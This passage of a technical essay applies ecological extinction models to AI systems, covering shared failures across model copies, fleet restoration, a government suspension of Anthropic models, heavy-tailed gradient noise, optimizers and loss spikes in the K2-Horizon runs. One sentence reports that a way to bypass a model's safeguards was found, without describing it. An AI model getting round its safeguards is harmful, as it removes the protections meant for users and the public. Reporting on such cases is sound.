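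Safety engineers often summarize a mix of individual and shared failures with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failure rate that comes from events that hit the whole group. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give 1–10% as typical for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of one AI model share the same design, so the 1–10% range is probably too low for faults in the model itself.

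Even a small beta factor makes early loss of the whole fleet much more likely. With a factor of 5% and the same overall failure rate of 0.1 per year, a shock that destroys all the machines arrives once in 200 years on average. The mean time until the last of the 10,000 machines fails drops only from 98 years to 80, but the chance of losing them all in the first year rises from practically zero to about one in 200. Adding machines can't raise the mean above 200 years, whereas it could raise the mean without limit if failures were independent.

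A beta factor measured on pairs of units does not determine how many units one event will disable. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of shared failure, all set to the same dependence between any two components. In systems of 30 components where, for any pair, half of one component's failure rate came from events that also hit the other, the average number lost in the first event ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. Testing AI copies two at a time could therefore measure their shared failures accurately without showing how much of a fleet one event would stop.

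### What counts as a population in AI

The nearest thing to a population in AI is a fleet of running copies, but copies don't breed. An operator (the company or person who runs them) starts as many as demand and hardware allow, and restarts, replaces or withdraws them. Recovery therefore doesn't depend on the number of survivors. Two animals would have to double their numbers more than twelve times to reach 10,000, whereas an operator can start 10,000 copies when none are running, as long as the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are still stored.

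A model with no running copies would be extinct by Lande's definition, but its operator could revive it if the weights were saved. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, retires a model, requests to that model fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations*. But Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Losing the weights would be closer to a species dying out, and that risk depends on where the backups are, not on how many copies are running.

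A whole fleet can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its members' survival. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was a common shock, because one event stopped every publicly available copy and a larger fleet would have been no safer. Access began to return on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, but a calculation of the time to extinction would have ended on June 12 and left out this recovery.

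The order stopped two of Anthropic's models, including every copy of Fable 5, and left the others running. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether we count copies of Fable 5 or Anthropic's models. A customer who could switch to another model may have lost only some quality.

For most AI systems, extinction is also the wrong thing to measure. Conservationists want a species to survive, but an operator who finds that a model gives dangerous advice wants every copy to stop, because copies that run longer do more harm. The better measure is usually the harm that copies do while they run or the amount of work that a failure destroys, both of which accumulate over time rather than happening once, as extinction does.

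Common shocks make the yearly total of mistakes vary more without changing its average. Suppose each of 10,000 copies averages one harmful mistake per decade, or 1,000 a year across all copies. If the copies make mistakes independently, the yearly total would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. If they all make them at once, it would be zero in about nine years out of ten and 10,000 or more in the other. The long-run harm is the same in both cases if every mistake does equal harm. Simultaneous mistakes are worse when harm rises faster than the number of mistakes, for example because 10,000 victims need help in the same week.

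### When replacement counts as renewal

An operator who replaces failed copies restores a fleet's numbers as breeding restores a population's, and usually faster. Renewal in Lande's model only means that numbers recover, and the arithmetic is the same however that happens. On this view, a well-run fleet resembles the model's growing populations, for which rare shocks are the main danger, and the cases without regrowth have little relevance to AI.

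This is right if replacement is fast and the new copies don't have the fault that stopped the old ones. Lagos and colleagues assume similar conditions in their maintenance model, where operators notice every failure immediately, repairs take no time, and every component works afterwards. They also mention research on imperfect repair, which leaves a component worse than new.

The risk of extinction from repeated halvings depends heavily on how quickly the operator restores the fleet. If the operator restores it to 10,000 copies within a year of each halving, extinction requires thirteen more halvings during that year. When halvings occur once a decade on average, the chance of that is about one in 10^23. If restoration takes a century, the chance is about one in five. AI operators can often restart copies long before the next failure, so fast restoration is usual after ordinary crashes. Training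 runs recover similarly, by returning to a saved state.

Fast replacement also changes which failures matter. In the example of 10,000 machines with a beta factor of 5%, if none are replaced, separate failures have a 60% chance of using up all the machines before the shared shock comes. With prompt replacement, separate failures don't accumulate, and the shared shock is practically the only way to lose all the machines at once. Replacement makes the system safer overall, but it also makes rare shocks the main danger here, much as growth did for Lande's populations.

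The condition about faults is harder to meet. Young animals are no hardier than the ones that died, but they are born after the winter is over. Similarly, if a copy stopped because of a bad memory chip, the operator can restart it on another machine. But if it stopped because of a flaw in the weights, its replacement has the same flaw and will fail as soon as the same kind of input arrives. Restarting restores the number of copies, but to get a working fleet the operator has to retrain the model, block the input or switch to a different model, which can each take far longer than a restart.

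In June 2026, restarting copies would not have helped Anthropic, because the order also applied to every new copy. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, a weakness that all copies of a model would share. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department lifted its controls in return for Anthropic's promises to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

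## Heavy-tailed noise in training gradients

A large enough shock can destroy even a system that recovers fully between shocks. If every catastrophe halves the population, no single one can wipe out a population of 10,000. But when shock sizes have a power-law tail, there is no largest shock, and a large population gives much less protection. In 2019, three researchers argued that the random errors in neural network training gradients have this kind of tail.

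### When one shock is enough

A population whose logarithmic losses have a power-law tail has no persistence exponent, because the average of e^(θε) is infinite for every positive θ. Its mean time to extinction grows more slowly than any power of K. If it usually recovers between shocks, it lasts until a single shock exceeds its whole log size, ln K. With λ shocks per year, the mean time to extinction is about

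1/(λ × P(ε > ln K))

Suppose a shock comes once a decade and always removes at least half the population, and the log losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2. The chance that one shock ends a population of 10,000 is (0.693/9.21)², or about 0.6%, so the population lasts about 1,770 years on average. A population of a million lasts about 3,970 years. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold multiplies the time by only 2.25, compared with nearly 800 when every shock halved the population and long-run growth was 5% a year.

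In this example, the time to extinction rises with the square of ln K, so something close to Shaffer's logarithmic rule holds even for growing populations when shocks follow a power law.

### Escape from a stable state

Physicists study a similar problem, in which random pushes move a marble around the bottom of a bowl until it escapes. In *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004) compared Gaussian pushes with Lévy noise, which includes sudden jumps whose sizes have a power-law tail. The tail index α lies between 0 and 2, and smaller values mean heavier tails. Their interest came from climate science, where Ditlevsen had found noise with an α of about 1.75 in Greenland ice cores that record abrupt warmings during the last ice age.

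Under Gaussian noise of strength s, the mean time to escape a basin grows like exp(2 × height/s²), where height is measured from the bottom of the basin to its rim. Under Lévy noise, it grows like (width/s)^α, where width is the horizontal distance to the rim. With a height and width of 1, an α of 1.5, and the less important factors left out, the Gaussian time at s = 0.5 is e^8, or about 3,000, and the Lévy time is about 2.8. Halving s to 0.25 raises the Gaussian time to e^32, or about 79 trillion, but the Lévy time only to 8.

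Gaussian noise has to push the marble all the way up the slope, so the height of the rim matters most. A single Lévy jump can carry it over the rim, however high the rim is. With s = 0.25 and a rim at distance 1 on both sides, jumps longer than 0.5 come about once every 2.1 units of time, and about 35% of them are longer than 1. Escape therefore takes about 2.1/0.35, or 6 units, on average. Both this calculation and the one for extinction multiply the rate of large shocks by the chance that one is large enough.

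Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2007), in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, found that when the noise is weak, large jumps cause the escape no matter how light their tail is, so a power law is not required. One jump is enough if the tail falls more slowly than exponentially, but if it falls faster, several large jumps have to combine, as several halvings do to end a population. The Gaussian result holds only if the jumps become smaller and more frequent at the same time, which is also how Schlomann turned catastrophes into a diffusion.

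### Gradient noise as a series of jumps

To train a neural network, developers adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill and then repeats the calculation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a random batch of the data at each step:

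new parameters = old parameters − η × (full gradient + noise)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole dataset.

If we picture the loss as a landscape, training moves down into a valley, and gradient noise could push it out again. Many researchers believe that models from wide valleys do better on new data. The usual analysis treated the noise as Gaussian. Escape would then depend mainly on a valley's depth and much less on its width, which made it hard to explain why training would settle in wide valleys.

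Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Lévy noise instead and used the theory of escape times. In the simplest case, with two valleys, the ratio of the times training spends in them equals the ratio of their widths raised to the power α, the noise's tail index. If one valley is twice as wide as the other and α is 1.1, training spends about 2.1 times as long in the wider one, regardless of their depths.

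They estimated α from how quickly sums of the noise grow as more values are added, since heavier tails make sums grow faster. The sum of 100 independent Gaussian numbers is typically 10 times as large as one of them. For α-stable distributions, the family that describes Lévy noise, the sum is typically 100^(1/α) times as large, or about 66 times if α is 1.1. They computed the noise of every batch in a dataset, put the values for all the parameters into one long list, and compared the typical size of sums with that of single values.

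On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, α was 1.1–1.2 for simple networks and 1.0–1.1 for image networks large enough to perform well, compared with 2 for a Gaussian. Larger batches hardly changed α. In almost all the experiments, α fell quickly at the start, and the run made a sudden jump when α reached its lowest point. In the example described, accuracy dropped at the jump and then recovered. The results did not show whether the run had moved to another valley or to a better part of the same one.

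They concluded that jumps move training out of narrow valleys, however deep, and that training stays longer in wide ones. On this account, the noise does come as large shocks, but the shocks help training find a good model by moving it out of bad valleys.

### Clipping an extreme gradient

Large shocks look less helpful in work on language models. Developers usually train these models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradients, because plain SGD does much worse. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, suggested that heavy-tailed noise was one reason SGD does worse. They compared the overall size of the noise in each batch for ResNet-50, an image model, and BERT, an early transformer language model. The noise stayed close to its average size in ResNet-50, but some BERT batches were far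 noisier than others. The estimated variance for BERT had still not settled after nearly ten million samples.

Plain SGD can provably fail when gradient noise has infinite variance, even if the loss is a simple parabola. If the step size doesn't depend on the gradient, the expected squared gradient is infinite after a single step. One remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. If τ is 1, a gradient of length 50 keeps its direction but moves the parameters only as far as a gradient of length 1 would.

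Clipping the largest gradients biases the average. When α is 1.5, raising the clipping threshold 100-fold lowers Zhang and colleagues' bound on this bias tenfold but raises their bound on the mean square of the gradient tenfold. Even with clipping, training is slower when the noise is heavy-tailed. Under their guarantees, halving the remaining gradient takes 16 times as many steps when the variance is finite and 32 times as many when α is 1.5. They proved that no method can improve on these rates in general, except by a constant factor.

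In the ecological model, clipping would correspond to a limit on the log loss from any one catastrophe. This limit would make the average of e^(θε) finite and restore the persistence exponent. Several large losses in a row could still end the population, just as several clipped gradients in the same wrong direction can still move the model's parameters far off course.

In the BERT experiments, clipping made SGD faster, but it remained well behind Adam. Zhang and colleagues then clipped each parameter's gradient separately, with thresholds that adapted to recent gradients. The largest model predicted 71.0% of hidden words correctly when trained this way, compared with 70.6% when trained with Adam.

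### Unequal parameters can look like shocks

Gradient noise pooled across parameters can have a heavy tail even if no parameter ever receives a shock. Suppose 99 parameters have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. About one value in 300 in the combined list is more than ten times the list's standard deviation from zero, which would practically never happen with a single Gaussian. These large values all come from the parameter with the noisier gradient and are ordinary for that parameter.

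The estimator that Şimşekli and colleagues used would not detect this. It assumes that all the values come from one α-stable distribution with a common scale, and it returns a tail index even if they don't. For the 100 Gaussian parameters, with the values in random order and in groups of 100, it gives an α of about 1.2, similar to the published figures. A larger batch would shrink the noise of all 100 parameters by the same factor and leave the estimate at 1.2. Differences between parameters could therefore also explain why batch size had so little effect.

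Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested this on LeNet, a small image network with 62,006 parameters, by recording 5,000 batch gradients without updating the network between batches. In 82% of the batches, the gradients across parameters were compatible with a power law. When they followed each parameter from batch to batch, 67% of the parameters had gradients compatible with a Gaussian, and none had gradients compatible with a power law.

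For the comparison with ecology, it matters more how the noise behaves over time, since a catastrophe is a sudden change. Most of LeNet's parameters received steady noise, which is a serious objection to the 2019 estimate but doesn't rule out heavy tails in other models.

Confirming a power law is difficult even in a simple case. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) describes SGD with one parameter and normally distributed data, where theory predicts that the parameter itself has a power-law tail with an index of about 2.9. In the paper's simulation of ten million steps, a power law looked like the best fit, but a statistical test could not rule out a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster.

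The evidence for language models is stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured the noise of each batch as a whole, so unequal parameters cannot explain why some batches were so much noisier than others. They also criticized the earlier estimate, and found that the noise it described was well concentrated when they treated it as a single vector. *Open Problem* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites new measurements from the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, that again show heavy-tailed noise.

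The variance of gradient noise cannot be infinite if the dataset is fixed. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) points out that a finite dataset offers only finitely many gradients at any point in training, so one of them must be the largest. That largest gradient may grow with the dataset, though, and if it is big enough, infinite variance can be a useful approximation.

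### Adam's advantage without the noise

If Adam outperforms gradient descent mainly because it copes better with noisy gradients, its advantage should shrink as the noise does. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks by increasing the batch size until each step used almost the whole dataset. The gap between Adam and gradient descent stayed the same or grew. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, closed most of the gap. Heavy tails may still matter in small batches, but the experiments show that Adam's advantage doesn't depend on noise.

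Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD can train language models well with small batches, where the noise is strongest. With careful tuning, SGD matched Adam on a 160-million-parameter model at a batch size of 64 but fell behind at 1,024. On a one-billion-parameter model, it outperformed Adam with batches of 16 sequences.

Without clipping, the small-batch runs did as well as with it, but the large-batch runs diverged (their loss grew out of control). If extreme samples were the main danger, the small-batch runs should have needed clipping most, because they average over fewer examples. The large-batch runs also used higher learning rates, which may have made them unstable.

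A different heavy tail, in word frequencies, better explains Adam's advantage. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) showed in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that gradient descent learns rare words much more slowly than common ones, while word frequency affects Adam less. They reproduced the effect in image models and even linear models by making some classes much rarer than others.

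Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, reduced the problem to a model that only learns how often each word occurs, with no context and no noise. They assumed the k-th most common word's frequency is proportional to 1/k, so in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the most common makes up about 10% of the text and the rarest about 0.001%. If the model starts by giving every word the same probability, its first gradient is about 1,100 times as large for the most common word as for the rarest. Gradient descent therefore hardly changes the model's estimate for the rarest word, while sign descent moves both by the same amount. Yadav and colleagues proved that sign descent needs fewer steps than gradient descent when the vocabulary is large.

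In this model, rare words are always present in the data, so they slow gradient descent at every step rather than causing sudden shocks. The account is incomplete because, as Srećković and colleagues note, unequal word frequencies don't directly explain why SGD can catch up when batches are small.

### How Adam responds to an outlier

Adam keeps one running average of each parameter's gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With common settings, a new gradient makes up 10% of the first average and its square makes up 0.1% of the second. Suppose a parameter's gradient is always 1, except for a single value of 1,000. The next step is only about 3.2 times as long as usual. Including its effect on later steps, the outlier moves the parameter about as far as 32 ordinary steps would, compared with 1,000 under plain SGD.

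The average of the squares takes much longer to return to normal. Just after the outlier has faded from the first average, an ordinary gradient produces a step about a thirtieth of its usual length, and the step length takes about 5,800 training steps to recover to half its usual value. Lande's populations resume growth at full speed after a catastrophe, but in training most of the harm may come from the slow recovery.

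Sign-based methods have a proven rate of convergence under heavy-tailed noise, but nobody has shown whether AdamW, the variant of Adam that most developers of large language models use, can match it. Yu and colleagues constructed a case for certain settings with a long memory of past gradients, in which rare outliers keep AdamW's steps so short that the parameters remain far from a solution.

Oowada and Iiduka have since proved that the original Adam can converge under noise with infinite variance, though more slowly as the tail gets heavier. Their proof requires gradually reducing the weight Adam gives to past gradients. It also doesn't cover infinite variance under the smoothness condition that most analyses use, so the question about AdamW remains open.

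### Noise and the outcome of a run

Noise can also improve a model. In *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026) deliberately added noise to RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. At each step they skipped a random half of the updates and doubled the rest, which left the average update unchanged. On a language model with 130 million parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.6 to 21.8. A doubled step raises the loss more where the loss curves sharply, so the random skipping steers training towards flatter regions.

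This supports part of what Şimşekli and colleagues proposed, since the noise does influence which solution training finds. That influence doesn't require Lévy jumps, because every update is either skipped or doubled and the added noise has no heavy tail.

Joo and colleagues then added a rule that weakens updates that don't align with the gradient's recent direction. In a small test model, this version did about as well as Adam on normally distributed data and clearly better on heavy-tailed data. On a billion-parameter model, RMSProp alone diverged at every learning rate they tried, but with random skipping and the new rule it reached a lower perplexity than any other method they tested.

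These experiments offer little evidence that heavy-tailed gradient noise makes training runs fail. The large-batch runs that diverged without clipping had less noise than the small-batch runs that did not diverge, and the RMSProp run that diverged had no random skipping. Studying sudden rises in the loss, which some researchers attribute to heavy-tailed data, is a more direct way to look for such failures. In the theory of escape times, a run that leaves a valley can go on to find a better one, so leaving is not in itself a failure.

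## Loss spikes in the K2-Horizon training runs

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss, which usually falls again soon afterwards. A language model's loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next in the text. At a loss of 0.9, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.9), or 41%. If the loss jumps to 5.4, that probability drops to about 0.5%.

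*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, contains unusually detailed data on loss spikes. It covers six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The K2 team, which built the models, released the training logs and counted the spikes in stretches of training that it later threw away.

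### Counting the spikes

To decide whether a rise is unusual, the K2 team compares the loss y at each step with its median m over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run:

z = (y − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from the running median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. Medians work well here because a few very large losses barely change them. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

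Gaussian noise alone in the loss would push z above 5 only once or twice in the runs' combined 5.45 million steps, but the final versions of the runs contain 977 episodes.

The team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A monitoring program restarts the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss stays high for ten steps in a row, and engineers can manually restart it from an earlier one. The team calls it a rollback when a run goes back more than 250 steps. The abandoned steps form a discarded branch.

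| Run | Steps | Episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
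| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The 375B model trained on a different mixture of data in each phase. It had 267 episodes in phase 1, 184 of them on discarded branches. There were 40 rollbacks over both phases, and spikes preceded 35 of them.

The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B model had 509 episodes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 episodes. The training text therefore can't be the only thing that determines how often a run spikes. The 7B model's learning rate was twice as high as the 32B model's, which might explain the first difference, but the 3.7B and 36B models had the same peak learning rate.

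### How large the spikes are

Half of the phase 1 episodes last four steps or fewer. Their median peak is a z of about 17, and the largest is about 950. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15. On that scale, a z of 950 would be a loss of about 12, which is roughly what a model would get by giving equal probability to the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary.

*K2-Horizon* describes these spikes as "brief but heavy-tailed", but supports this with the median and maximum peaks rather than a fitted tail exponent. The 83 episodes in the final run had a median peak of 17 and a maximum of 950, which allow a rough check. If the peaks above 5 followed an exponential distribution with that median, the largest of 83 would probably be about 90, and a peak of 950 would practically never happen. If they followed a power law starting at 5 with the same median, α would be about 0.57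 and the largest peak would probably exceed 20,000. The actual maximum lies between these two estimates, and a lognormal distribution could match both the median and the maximum. The spikes therefore seem to be heavy-tailed, but there is no evidence here that they follow a power law.

A fit to the released logs would have to include the discarded branches, because rollbacks remove many of the worst spikes from the final run. If the team stopped a branch while its loss was still rising, the recorded peak is a lower limit on how high the loss would have gone. The fit would also have to count repeated attempts at the same stretch of training as one event. Even then, a few hundred episodes might not be enough to distinguish a power law from a lognormal, since this was difficult even with ten million simulated steps of gradient descent.

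A spike's height is also a poor predictor of the damage. The example with a z of 15 lasted a single step and had no visible effect on later training. A much longer spike began at step 84,114, on a branch the team later discarded. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and still hadn't returned to normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike over the same steps the second time. The rollback meant repeating about 2,550 steps, or 1.2% of phase 1.

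### Spikes that return on replay

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the 375B model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team resumed from step 199,500. Six attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. If spikes came from a Poisson process, a resumed run would be no more likely to spike there than anywhere else. With 267 spike episodes in 210,000 steps, the chance of a spike in any given five steps would be about 0.6%, and the chance of five in six attempts would be less than one in ten billion.

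The team got past this point only after rolling back further, to step 196,000. Spikes then recurred near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let the run continue. It had deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, because engineers can use repeated failures at one step to identify which checkpoint to inspect.

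If the data came in the same order each time, the batches alone can't have caused these spikes, because the run later went through them safely. In that case, the spikes came from the combination of those batches and the state of the model and optimizer at step 199,500. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar observation by the developers of PaLM, an earlier Google language model. When they replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return.

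Unusual data can still cause some spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the training of Mellum 2, a smaller language model, to text with very little variety, such as one token repeated throughout a passage. The loss also had 16 small, evenly spaced dips in each phase of training, because duplicate documents had ended up at about the same position in each of the 16 parts of the dataset.

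If each of the forty-odd attempts from step 200,500 ended in a spike, one difficult stretch produced more than a fifth of the 184 discarded episodes. Phase 1 therefore probably had well under 267 separate problems.

The replays show that some spikes are not independent, although their timing over a whole run can look almost random. If spike episodes were equally likely throughout the run, 40% of them would be expected in the first 40%. The actual share was 43% for the 7B model and 46% for the 3.7B model. A steady overall rate doesn't show that individual spikes are independent.

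The K2 team also tested whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, predicts spikes. It estimated the chance that a spike starts at each step of the 375B run, adjusting for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. At the average rate in phase 1, that raises the chance per step from about one in 790 to one in 410. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable association with spikes. The team suspects that the rise in the last ten steps is already part of the spike.

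### Where the instability comes from

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed that the running average of squared gradients, which Adam uses to scale down its steps, can cause spikes even when the loss is a simple parabola and there is no random noise. As training approaches the bottom, the gradients shrink, so the average shrinks and the steps grow relative to the gradient. Eventually each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side. The gradients then start to grow, but the average still consists mostly of old values and keeps falling. In their example, the loss spiked between step 782, when the steps became too long, and step 845, when the average caught up.

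A setting called β2 controls how quickly old gradients lose weight in the average. At the common default of 0.999, a squared gradient loses half its weight in about 690 steps, and at 0.95 in about 14. Lowering β2 reduced the spikes in two language models, with about 10 million and 187 million parameters. It also stabilized the chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), where the loss had risen in steps and did not recover with further training. However, Bai and colleagues' theory covers only a one-dimensional parabola, and they note that their curvature measurements are hard to extend to models far above 200 million parameters.

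In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) attribute spikes to heavy-tailed data and a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. They reproduced the effect in linear regression, where the i-th input component is Gaussian with standard deviation i^(−α). Spikes appeared near the divergence point when α was 0.9, but training diverged without spiking first when α was 0.3.

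"Heavy-tailed" here describes how unequal the components' variances are. At an α of 0.9, the first component has about 4,000 times the variance of the hundredth, compared with 16 times at 0.3. Each component is still Gaussian from one step to the next, so the data contains no sudden shocks. Random errors average out when many components matter about equally, but if a few dominate, the loss can surge whenever the accumulated errors line up with them.

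Tian and Paquette also trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and produced spikes by raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.999. Two of these runs used the same data in the same order but started from different random parameters. Their ordinary fluctuations in loss matched, but they spiked at different steps. Simulations started from saved states at step 21,000 correctly showed that both runs were prone to spikes, but not when a spike would occur. Only one run spiked in the next thousand steps.

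Chen and colleagues studied limited numerical precision. Language models give every possible next token a score, and only the differences between the scores matter. Adam makes the scores drift up or down together, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds large numbers coarsely. Scores of 1.1 and 1.2 remain distinct, while 101.1 and 101.2 both become 101.

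Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on about 28 times the usual number of tokens. Runs that kept the final layer entirely in BF16 failed first. Runs that stored that layer's parameters in a more precise 32-bit format but calculated in BF16 failed later. Runs that used 32 bits throughout the layer remained stable with all five random seeds. Chen and colleagues call these failures time bombs because a run looks healthy for most of its length, then gets steadily worse without recovering.

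Brief spikes from which the runs recovered depended strongly on normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. In five pairs of otherwise identical runs, these spikes disappeared when the network could also learn how strongly to scale each number after normalization. During one spike, the model should have completed "Commandery" but assigned almost all the probability to a different ending, with a loss of 610 on that one token. Replacing the last token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Skipping the batches that set off spikes only delayed the next ones. All these experiments used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures, often hundreds of times the 375B model's, so the results may not carry over to large runs.

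The K2-Horizon runs used a β2 of 0.95, at which Tian and Paquette's model trained normally, so an average over hundreds of steps can't explain the spikes. The team also clipped large gradients, which affected about 1.5% of steps in phase 1, but spikes still occurred. Low numerical precision remains a possible cause, because the team did most of the calculation in BF16.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of that model's spikes to low precision and to extreme values inside the network. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Spikes in its experiments coincided with severe overloading of experts, and at each of ten spikes the busiest expert received more than seven times its fair share of tokens. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of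 spikes in large runs as an open problem.

In each of these explanations, a run's own earlier steps make it unstable. A spike can then start without a large outside shock, either on an ordinary batch or with no randomness at all. In the log, the spike looks like a rare catastrophe in Lande's model, but its probability depends on the run's history.

### Runs with few or no spikes

*K2-V2* (2025) reports that the K2 team's previous model, with 70 billion parameters, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training. In K2-Horizon, that share was 91% for the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, and between 43% and 67% for the others. The previous model and the 0.9B model gradually lowered their learning rates, while the others held theirs at the peak. The K2 team thinks holding the rate at its peak is why spikes continued later in training, though the models differed in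 other ways too.

Some recent large runs had almost no loss spikes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports none for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and none for the two smaller Trinity models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single isolated spike in a whole run. These counts are hard to compare with K2-Horizon's, because a detector that flags every z above 5 can pick up brief rises that are easy to miss on a graph.

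A finished run may also follow less successful attempts. *How Not to Blow Up* (Atkins, 2026), the announcement of a talk on a run of the same size, describes a pattern of failure in which the model sent too many tokens to some experts and then stopped improving. The slides *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026) list random collapses of experts and random spikes in the gradient norm, followed by "one golden goose run". Spikes are therefore avoidable even at this scale, but a final run's clean record doesn't show how many attempts it took.

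### Damage and abandoned runs

A narrow spike usually needs no response. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that wide spikes can push a model's test results close to random guessing. The K2 team had also seen them harm its earlier model's performance, so it rolled that model back only for wide spikes. A rollback replaces the damaged model with an earlier, undamaged version and discards the training done since. The 375B model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or 2% of phase 1. A rollback removes only recent progress, however high the loss went, unlike Lande's catastrophes, which remove a fraction of the whole population.

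Rollback doesn't remove the cause, though. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it restored training only until the spikes came back. The developers added an automatic response that rolls training back a short way and, for a while, assigns tokens to experts using choices calculated in advance. They also limited extreme values inside the network.

It also works only if someone notices the problem. During a later stage of training, the K2-Horizon 3.7B model's scores on two standard tests fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points without any spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluation, but monitoring only the loss would not have revealed the drop.

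A spike would be fatal if the developers could not continue from any saved state, because every checkpoint already contained the fault or because repairing it would take more resources than starting again. Time bombs come closest to this because the drift builds up over much of the run, so recent checkpoints contain it too. In one example from *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026), a 450-million-parameter model trained normally on 25 billion tokens before its gradient norm grew a thousandfold. It still completed all 50 billion tokens, but with a worse loss than a run that used more precise arithmetic.

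The closest case among large runs is a 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open project that publishes its training records. It had many more loss spikes than the project's earlier runs, and after about 70,000 steps the developers gave up on their original design. They added QK-Norm, which limits the size of some of the numbers in the model's attention layers, and continued the run with the existing parameters and optimizer state.

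None of these accounts describes a large run that its developers abandoned because of a spike. This is only weak evidence that fatal spikes are rare, because developers who abandon a run have little reason to write a technical report about it.

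## Hardware interruptions in very large training runs

Hardware faults resemble the catastrophes in Lande's model more closely than loss spikes do, because a memory chip can break at any time, however well training is going. They are also common enough in large runs for engineers to measure how often they happen and how much each one disrupts training.

### Why one chip can stop a run

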